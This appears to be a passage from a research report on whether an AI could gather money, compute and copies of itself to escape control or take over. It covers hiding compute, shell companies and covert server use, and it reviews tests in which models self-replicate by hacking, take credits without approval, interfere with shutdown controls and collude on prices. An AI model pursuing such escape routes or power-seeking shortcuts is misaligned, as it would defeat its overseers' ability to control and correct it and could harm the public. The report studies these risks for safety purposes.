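In the mathematical models, an AI can fail because it lacks a small initial stake, but the models don't show how large that stake would be in practice. Enough public data now exists to make a fair estimate of the computers needed. Estimating the money requires guessing how fast an AI could earn it, and any estimate for factories and power stations depends almost entirely on robots that don't exist yet.

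### The computers one copy needs

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A computer must hold all of them in fast memory to run the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, uses Kimi K2.6 as an example in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese model that anyone can download, and it has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes. NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which come in racks of 72, have about 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, so the model needs at least two. It needs seven of the older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, and in practice that means a server with eight.

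That is far beyond a home computer, but the second copy needs much less than the first. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the chips have to read the weights out of memory, and one reading can serve many tasks at once. By Epoch AI's theoretical figures for a rack of GB200 chips, the reading takes about 868 milliseconds per thousand tokens, whether the rack is working on one task or several hundred. Each extra task adds about half a millisecond to the total. At around 870 tasks, calculation replaces memory as the bottleneck, and sharing the reading among more tasks saves no further time.

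A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures this more directly. It replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing software and counts how many agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. NVIDIA, which has an interest in the result, reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 1.4 per chip for the older H200. At that rate, a full GB300 rack would run about 4,100 agents. NVIDIA gives the lowest acceptable speed as 30 tokens per second and Artificial Analysis lists 20, but both are much faster than anyone can type.

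A rough price follows from OpenAI's bills. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), media reports put OpenAI's spending on rented computing at $16 billion in 2025. Over that year, its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second on paper. That works out at about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, though a small customer would probably pay more. At that price:

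| Hardware | Rent per month | Agents | Rent per agent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200 chips | About $11,700 | 11 | About $1,000 |
| Rack of 72 GB300 chips | About $250,000 | 4,100 | About $60 |

So an AI that wants to run itself faces a fixed start-up cost much like the one in the examples based on Gans's model. If it can afford only a small server, it also pays about 17 times as much per agent as a rival that can fill a rack. But the cost is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall in the price of a given level of AI performance at about 13-fold per year since 2023. If that continued for another year, $11,700 worth of performance would cost about $900. (The AI's opponents would get the same discount, and could spend it on better models.)

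### Karnofsky's millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes in 2022 that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them if there were enough AIs. He assumed that AIs with roughly human abilities were coordinating to overthrow humanity, and asked only whether they could succeed. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the computers to run an enormous number of copies.

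Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that suited human-level AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would use 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to create the model could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

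The world now has roughly enough chips for such a training run. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10³⁰ operations in a year would take about 16 million of them. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. Karnofsky's training run would have occupied every AI chip then running for a year, and in practice for longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

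Data on real models give another way to count copies. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power, could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. The total depends on how much text the model has to keep in view. Dividing by 35 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI assumed each user would want, gives the number of copies that could work at once:

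| Chips at the end of 2025 | What each copy uses or does | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| All running AI chips | Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations per second | About 320 million |
| All GB200s and GB300s | Tasks with 8,000 tokens of input | About 570 million |
| All GB200s and GB300s | Tasks with 25,000 tokens of input | About 170 million |
| All GB200s and GB300s | Tasks with 128,000 tokens of input | About 14 million |
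| All GB300s | NVIDIA's benchmark result | About 86 million |
| OpenAI's chips | Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations per second | About 35 million |

Karnofsky's figure holds up well for the whole world, but not for a single developer. OpenAI probably had the most computing power of any leading laboratory at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it could have run tens of millions of copies rather than hundreds of millions. The gap may close soon. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that over a recent year computing capacity grew 2.6-fold and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. At those rates, a developer that started with OpenAI's chips would be able to run 300 million copies by some point between mid-2027 and early 2028, well before 2036.

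However, one copy of an AI doesn't equal one human worker. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day's work. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours, a day's work is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's output at the time would have matched that of 80 million people. But on software tasks with a known human completion time, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day's work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

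These AIs also count as workers only for tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI noted at the time that people could do many tasks that AIs couldn't, however much computing the AIs used. Karnofsky assumed that his copies could do anything a remote worker could, which may be a stronger assumption than the number of copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique on the EA Forum, also questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of radically new workers who all arrived within about a year. Its author still found an AI takeover plausible and didn't think it required so many copies.

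### Where the copies would live

The obvious objection to Karnofsky is that people could switch the servers off. Ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Power consumption would also reveal the copies. At NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, 300 million agents on the newest chips would draw about 5 gigawatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other overheads. OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

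Karnofsky accepted that people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, so he thought the AIs would need a "headquarters" where they could safely run computers, do research and build equipment. A human ally might rent the property in return for valuable inventions or a promise of good treatment later. The AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's own servers, appearing to work for the company while working for themselves. They would mostly behave well until they were ready, as people do before a revolution when an isolated attack would be hopeless.

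Karnofsky also considered a world where people had deliberately created very few AIs, and a single AI might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers and start earning money. To outsiders, it could look like a small firm renting computers for financial trading. He thought this world was in some ways more dangerous, because the AI would have little competition for unused hardware.

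On these estimates, a hidden headquarters could run as many AI agents as a large organisation has staff, but far fewer than there are people. One megawatt, enough for roughly 800 American homes, would run about 30,000 agents after allowing for overheads. That is three times Epoch AI's rough count of everyone employed at the leading AI companies, so it might be enough for a serious research programme. Only data centres that people build, power and watch could hold a population comparable to humanity's. Karnofsky's other scenario, in which companies create the copies themselves because it is profitable, is therefore more convincing.

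### From $10,000 to $1 billion

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) whether escaped AIs could earn money, spend it on chips and use the chips to run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. If they captured 5% of the market in email scams against businesses, they could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might use shell companies to get past checks on chip buyers, or buy ordinary gaming chips. METR thought that competent AIs could probably hide most of their computers by spreading them out.

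At the rack price above, an agent costs about $700 a year, so $300 million would pay for about 400,000 of them. Money doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle for a population of agents that already earns that much. But the 5% share is an assumption about how successful the AI would be, and it does little to explain how an AI starting from one server would reach that share.

The time needed depends mostly on the rate of growth. If an AI's holdings grow by a fraction *g* each month, it takes

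ln(100,000) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

months to turn $10,000 into $1 billion.

| Growth | Time to $1 billion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a month | About 10 years | |
| Tenfold a year | 5 years | Anthropic's revenue in 2025 |
| 3.3-fold a quarter | About 2.4 years | Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 |
| Doubling every month | About 17 months | |

An AI that doubled its money every month for 17 months would be growing faster than Anthropic did in 2025, with thousands of staff, legal contracts and willing customers. According to Epoch AI, no company of Anthropic's size had ever grown as fast as it did that year. The comparison isn't exact, because small sums can grow faster than large ones, partly because a trader with $1 billion affects prices and one with $10,000 hardly does.

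The calculation also leaves out rent. Suppose the AI has to pay $11,700 a month for its small server. Its holdings then grow only if they are larger than the rent divided by *g*, which is $117,000 at 10% a month and $11,700 if its money doubles monthly. Starting with $10,000, it goes bankrupt in the first month at the lower rate and in the third month at the higher one. With $20,000 and monthly doubling, it stays solvent and still reaches $1 billion in about 17 months. A few thousand dollars more at the start can therefore determine whether the AI goes bankrupt or becomes rich. An AI that stays on its developer's computers pays no rent, which gives it a good reason not to escape too early.

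One billion dollars would rent enough new chips to run about 1.4 million agents for a year, but it is only 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. To match that, an AI would have to double its spending almost six times, while bidding against companies already big enough to affect chip prices. Epoch AI thought that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the rental price of chips in 2026. This suggests that rising prices make growth more expensive for a very big buyer but don't stop it.

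### Power stations and chip factories

An AI that rents computers relies on an industry that people maintain. AI Impacts therefore argued that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably also destroy itself. Power stations and grids have many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each stage. Much of the necessary skill is held by engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

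The usual reply is that a very capable AI could build robots to do all this. AI Impacts answered that good robotic hands wouldn't be enough, since people have excellent hands and still take years to learn such work. An AI with long-term goals would want to test its replacement workforce before relying on it. People would notice an AI making its own semiconductors much more easily than they would notice that it was secretly hostile. The AI could instead try to enslave or persuade the skilled workers, but it would need all the relevant people across many countries, not just a few gullible ones. An AI that didn't care about surviving would have less reason to gather resources.

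A commenter objected that AI Impacts hadn't really tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view and had overlooked obvious partial solutions, such as keeping spare parts. If an AI needed only a tenth of the existing chips and stored the rest, chips that last six years in use could keep it running for about 60 years, provided they didn't deteriorate in storage. Electricity is a more urgent problem because the grid needs constant repairs, although a site with its own solar panels and batteries would need far fewer. With these measures, an AI could probably survive for a while without humanity, but it would have to start making replacements before its stock ran out.

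How fast it could do that is very uncertain. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson estimated that robots and automated factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with today's physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. The estimate assumes that the robots can already do every job involved, including those requiring the tacit knowledge that AI Impacts worried about. People would also have to build the first million robots.

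People may well build the automated industry an AI would need, which seems to be the main weakness in the AI Impacts argument. Companies have every incentive to build as many profitable automated chip factories as they can, and these would not cause the alarm that a secret factory would. The AI could then rely on industry that others had openly tested and paid for. An AI currently depends on people, which gives it a strong reason to keep them alive. The people who decide what to automate will largely determine how long that dependence lasts.

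### RAND's attempt to describe human extinction

The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this, using three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

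Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Pandemics were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, so an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal. The AI would still have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening.

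Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. People make more plastic than that each year, but the AI would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors stopping it.

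The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It must adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It must persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It must be able to keep operating after society collapses, in order to finish off the survivors.

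Vermeer thought somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He opposed halting AI development because people value its likely benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommended fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. The first three measures work by leaving less for an AI to seize, however intelligent it is.

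RAND's fourth requirement is the problem AI Impacts described. Together, the two analyses make sudden extermination by an early AI system look very unlikely, but they are less relevant to an AI that takes control first. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in charge could order some people to kill others, as human governments have done, and would have billions of years to finish. That is a fair criticism of treating extinction as a single attack, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which critics such as Davis doubt.

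RAND's three routes also omit the one in Bostrom's paperclip example, where the AI's factories cause human extinction even though that was never its objective. This route would require a vast self-sustaining industry, far more than spreading a disease would, but the AI wouldn't have to hunt down isolated villages in secret. RAND's study therefore doesn't test the last step of the resource argument.

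### Causing harm, holding power and surviving alone

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, covered more outcomes than RAND did. They distinguished between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but can never regain real influence over the future. They broke each path to disaster into steps and asked what could block each step. In a typical path, an AI does something hazardous, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails.

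They insisted that evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest, and gave no probabilities. A long path needs so much evidence because the chances of its steps multiply. If a path has six steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a chance of under 2%. At 90% per step, it is 53%. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce large ones about the outcome. A single weakness, such as one company's software running everywhere, could also raise the odds at several steps together.

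The two studies' claims about intention can both be right, though they appear to conflict. Vermeer wrote that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, while Sienicki and Sienicki held that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor any aim to harm people. RAND counted only the death of everyone, so an accident that killed most people wouldn't qualify. Disempowerment can also happen gradually, as people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

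What an AI needs therefore depends a great deal on which outcome one has in mind:

| Outcome | Computers | Help from people | Physical industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Possibly a single server | A few helpers, or access to existing weapons | None of its own |
| Lasting power over people | Enough to outplan its opponents, and safe from shutdown | Many people who obey it or depend on it | Existing industry, which people keep running |
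| Survival without people | A stock of chips, and later new ones | None | Mines, factories, power and repairs, all run by machines |

The shortage of robots protects people only against the outcome in the bottom row. An AI could dominate a society in which people still repaired the power lines and made the chips, much as the Spanish ruled Mexico with the labour of the people they had conquered. It could then have those people build the robots it lacked. Until the robots were ready, its subjects could stop work or cut the power, so it would have to keep enough of them loyal, frightened or unaware of who was in charge.

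## Controlled tests of whether AI can gain money, computers and copies of itself

An AI that had to support itself would need some money, a computer to run on and a working copy of its own weights. Researchers have tested separately whether models can obtain each of these. They have also used different experiments to test inclination, meaning whether models seek extra resources without being told to.

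### RepliBench and the stages of copying

RepliBench is a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 AI systems. The tests divide self-replication into four stages: obtaining computers, obtaining model weights, starting a copy on the new hardware and then keeping access. The tasks include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services run on new customers.

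According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The five strongest models in the third quarter of that year did best at obtaining computers and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access to them.

A model that scores 60% on separate tasks may have a lower chance of completing the whole sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of the four stages and could try each only once, it would get through all of them about 13% of the time. It could improve on that by trying again, unless a failed attempt alerted somebody. In the real world it would also have to stay hidden throughout.

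Models did best at the stages that involved getting money and machines, which is where critics of the resource argument expect an AI to get stuck. This may be partly because AISI simplified the tasks. Passing a mock identity check is easier than keeping an account open for months at a bank that looks for fraud. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in reality, or would try to.

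These abilities are recent. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model GPT-4o on tasks that involved replicating itself and acquiring resources, such as loading an open model onto a rented cloud account. GPT-4o completed some of the smaller steps but scored 0% on the full tasks across 100 trials.

### Copying onto poorly defended computers

By spring 2026, models had become much better at the copying stage. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had models break into a computer, transfer the necessary files and start a working copy there. Palisade had deliberately left security flaws in the target computers but did not tell the models what the flaws were.

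*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Of the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, one small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor succeeded in 33% and a larger one in 19%. The best rate a year earlier was 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

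The Qwen models copied themselves, but the percentages for the Claude and GPT models describe installing Qwen, because those models' own weights are secret. To escape, a Claude model would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic, which Palisade's test did not include. A Claude model that installs Qwen also gets a helper whose goals may differ from its own, which is the problem that Gans thought would make an AI regulate itself.

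In the longest run, Palisade gave the small Qwen model one prompt, and it spread across four computers in Canada, the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade then ended the run while the last copy was still working. Each copy needed only one processor, so starting one costs far less than the $11,700 a month estimated earlier for a server that could run a leading open model.

Whether such copies would multiply depends on how many times each one can try to copy itself. At a success rate of 33%, a copy must make more than three attempts, on average, to leave more than one successor. A successful attempt took about 50 minutes. If failed attempts take about as long, owners would have to notice an intruder within two or three hours to make the population shrink. Better defences would lower the success rate and give owners more time.

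Outside experts mostly objected that the targets were poorly defended. One, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described the results as a glimpse of how AI-powered hacking tools are developing, rather than a rogue AI breaking loose. Both points seem fair, but poorly defended computers also exist outside laboratories, and ordinary viruses have spread through them for decades. Unlike a virus, though, even the small Qwen model needs an expensive processor. Few home computers have one, and the owner of a rented one is likely to notice someone else using it.

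### Running a business for a simulated year

An AI that rented its computers instead of breaking into them would need an income. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests whether a model can earn one by running a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. In that run it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and looked for a support team that didn't exist. It then declared the business closed, and when the daily charge kept coming out of its account, it sent an emergency email complaining of unauthorised fees. One such failure would end an AI that depended on its earnings to keep running, even if its average result across runs was good.

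The later version, *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. According to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, the model runs the business for a simulated year and has to cope with adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the model's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

The best recent result comes from a competitive version, in which several models run vending machines near one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Rival AIs can therefore hold back each other's growth, as critics of the takeover argument expect, although these models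 also tried to cooperate at their customers' expense.

The benchmark usually starts models with $500, so a final balance of $11,182 is about 22-fold growth in a year, or roughly 30% a month. That rate is respectable by the standards of the earlier calculation about turning $10,000 into $1 billion, but it can't continue for long because each model has only one machine and customers from one street.

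The sum would also buy little computing. At the $2 an hour estimated earlier, an H100 costs about $17,500 a year, so the balance would pay for one chip for less than eight months. On a full rack of the newest chips, where an agent costs about $700 a year, the same money would support 15 agents for a year. An AI with this income could afford to run itself only if somebody let it rent a small share of a large system, and the system's owner could then switch the AI off.

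Researchers have begun to test larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of a supermarket, a cross-border shop and up to four online stores sharing a warehouse, and itself examines how performance changes with the size of the business. Size matters for bootstrapping because an AI can use the profits from one vending machine to expand only if it can also run more machines.

### A real shop and real trades

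Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench. Unlike simulated customers, the shop's real customers would try to talk Claude into giving things away for fun, and Claude lost money. Six months later, Anthropic recalled that employees had persuaded Claude to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

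A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools and additional shops in New York and London. The business made a profit, although The Decoder noted that the AI remained open to manipulation, made legal errors and was often too friendly to negotiate well. The change from loss to profit within months is good evidence of improving ability, but the conditions were unusually favourable for a new business. It started with premises, customers who worked upstairs and an owner who wanted it to succeed.

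Trading needs no premises, which makes it an attractive first step for an AI with a little money. In a contest called Alpha Arena, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and the same prompts, and let them trade cryptocurrency from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
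|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

(Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts the worst loss at 63%.) Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

The contest was too short to show that Qwen can trade and GPT-5 can't. DeepSeek was at one stage up more than $13,000 on its $10,000 stake, but it lost almost all of that profit before the end. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* pointed out that a contest would have to run for a long time, and others would have to repeat it, before anyone could distinguish the results from a random walk. The size of the losses is more informative than the ranking. A model that can lose more than half its money in 16 days is likely to go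 bankrupt before it grows, even if its trades are profitable on average. The models also faced real traders as opponents in every bet, unlike in the vending simulation.

### Whether models take resources unasked

In all of these tests, somebody told the model to copy software or make money. AISI reported in 2025 that it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously. Two experiments from 2026 examined more ordinary situations, in which a model could do its assigned job more easily by taking something it shouldn't.

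*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) made seven models the administrators of an isolated Linux computer. Each had to finish ten tasks in a row, such as setting up a service or creating a user account. The instructions never suggested seeking power, but a model might benefit from giving itself extra privileges or permanent access. In some runs, the model was told that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In some, it was told that people would review its work for shortcuts.

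An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. After Azarm and colleagues corrected for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acquiring unnecessary resources, which included collecting data the task didn't require, was rarer, at 0.87% before the correction. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged it in 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% with no added pressure.

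Azarm and colleagues checked that their method could detect power-seeking by explicitly telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. The check also shows that a model's own inclinations matter little if a person tells it to seek power and it complies, which is the danger that worried Gans most.

Even the low rates may be too high, because Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and started the next one in the queue without being asked, guessing what it involved from its name. Azarm and colleagues thought much of this was confusion. The rates may also be too low, because they had adjusted the judge to ignore some unnecessary use of administrator privileges and checked only a sample of the tasks it labeled harmless.

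*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the motive more directly. It gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut around it. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of budget, and the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could run a job on scarce graphics processors by using an account with higher privileges. Other shortcuts involved interfering with shutdown or maintenance controls.

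Across 1,680 runs, models took the shortcut in 86, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then compared versions of the tasks that differed in one feature:

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nobody can finish by the official procedure | +15.7 |
| The rules allow the shortcut | +6.2 |
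| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| Success is critical | 0.0 |
| Success is critical and the framing is existential, compared with critical alone | −0.5 |
| The allowed shortcut no longer helps, compared with one that does | −7.6 |

The bottom row is the best evidence here for instrumental convergence, because the models took an allowed shortcut less often when it was useless. As the top row shows, models in these tests took resources most often when they faced a shortage and had no approved way to fix it. This bears on the omnipotence objection, because critics regard scarcity as something that holds an AI back. An AI trying to get by on very little would often face such a shortage.

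The amounts were modest, however. When the official procedure left a shortfall of 500 credits, the model GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from the other team and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule, but it took what the task required and stopped, unlike Bostrom's agent, which keeps acquiring resources to recount its 32 paperclips. In Thorstad's terms, GLM-5.1 pursued a useful means but came nowhere near pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In 74 of the 83 shortcuts that a closer review confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first.

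Simple measures also reduced shortcuts. In a repeat of the blocked version with the two Gemini models, the shortcut rate was 13 out of 18. It fell to 4 out of 18 with a reminder of the policy, and to the same level when the model had an approved way to report that it was stuck.

### When the set-up suggests the behaviour

Earlier experiments often produced much higher rates, and critics have argued that the experimenters were partly responsible. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review that compares research on scheming AI with past attempts to teach apes language, observes that researchers often measure power-seeking by indirect signs, such as a model tampering with a chess game or overwriting a shutdown command to finish a set of maths problems. The chess tampering happened more when the prompt told the model that normal play couldn't win. Neither model gained any money or computers. Wiedermann-Möller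 and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of the shutdown result to ambiguous instructions, since the model had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown.

The same difficulty affects tests of unprompted copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one in which a model manages a service on a cluster of computers. Nobody mentions copying, but when the service comes under heavy load or runs short of resources, the model must decide whether to create more copies. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that significant replication risks were widespread among more than 20 models under such realistic pressures. But adding copies is a normal way to handle heavy load, and many operators would want it, so a model that does this may be doing its job well. The result would be more worrying if the model made copies that nobody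 could use or hid them from the operator.

Even a small change in who conducts a test can affect the result. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes automated audits in which another AI, the auditor, simulates Gemini's surroundings. The audits used neutral auditors and 17 scenarios, some of which gave Gemini a reason to preserve itself or seek power. When an auditor instead tried to provoke bad behaviour, the rate of such behaviour rose to as much as 8%. Gemini sometimes recognised that it was in a test. According to the post, this usually made it behave more safely, but could have the opposite effect if it concluded that its ability to deceive was being tested.

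These criticisms weaken the dramatic results more than the modest ones. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their tasks to avoid such hints and still found that most of the models took shortcuts, though at low rates. They found only 11 runs in which a model clearly expressed suspicion that it was being tested, although a model may suspect this without writing it down.

A low rate in one generation of models doesn't reliably predict the rate in the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on a real incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI warned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other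 settings.

### Opponents, longer periods and newer models

None of these experiments required a model to earn money, rent computers, copy itself and stay hidden, all while capable people tried to stop it. In AISI's 2025 report, the nearest test of opposition was a simulated computer network with nine goals for an attacker to reach. Of the first three goals, models increasingly reached the easiest but rarely the other two. No one defended Palisade's targets, and the most determined opposition in Project Vend came from employees who wanted tungsten at low prices.

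The runs in Azarm and colleagues' experiment were also short. Each lasted ten tasks of at most 25 turns, which they thought might be too little time for power-seeking to emerge. An administrator that stayed in place for months would have more to gain from quietly collecting privileges. Vending-Bench covers a simulated year, but the business stays about the same size, so a model never has to decide what to do with a large fortune. Tarsney's result implies that instrumental convergence predicts less about weak agents with many rivals, so restraint in a model that could gain only 500 credits is poor evidence about a model that could gain nearly everything.

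Failures in these tests go out of date quickly. GPT-4o's 0% and the 6% in Palisade's early trials were accurate, but developers have long since replaced those models. Palisade's 81% also comes from an older model. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and describes their overall cyber capabilities as its strongest so far. A model might also do badly on purpose. AISI found that some models can underperform when told to, but had not caught any doing so unprompted.

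More realistic tests would answer some of these questions, but they carry risks. In 2026, agents with internet access in one of AISI's cyber tests took sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included pausing the riskiest tests, restricting internet access and monitoring the agents as they work. These restrictions reduce the chance that an agent will do harm, but they also make it harder to test whether it could find money and computers on the open internet.

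## Measurements of how far AI speeds up its own development

An AI could also become more capable without earning or stealing anything, because companies already use their models to help build the next ones. In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps build a more capable successor, which then helps even more with the next one. A line of models could become very capable this way through a series of steps, none of which has to be large.

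In this form of bootstrapping, a model writes training code for its own company, which pays for the chips, electricity and staff because it has commercial reasons to want a better model. An escaped AI would have to pay for its own resources. The model doesn't need a resource-seeking goal or any wish for a successor. Gans expected a cautious AI to refuse to build a stronger helper, but here the company makes that decision. The company also keeps the resources it paid for, so the successor may be far more capable than the model that helped to build it but has no more money or computers of its own.

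### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of this speedup. A small METR team worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

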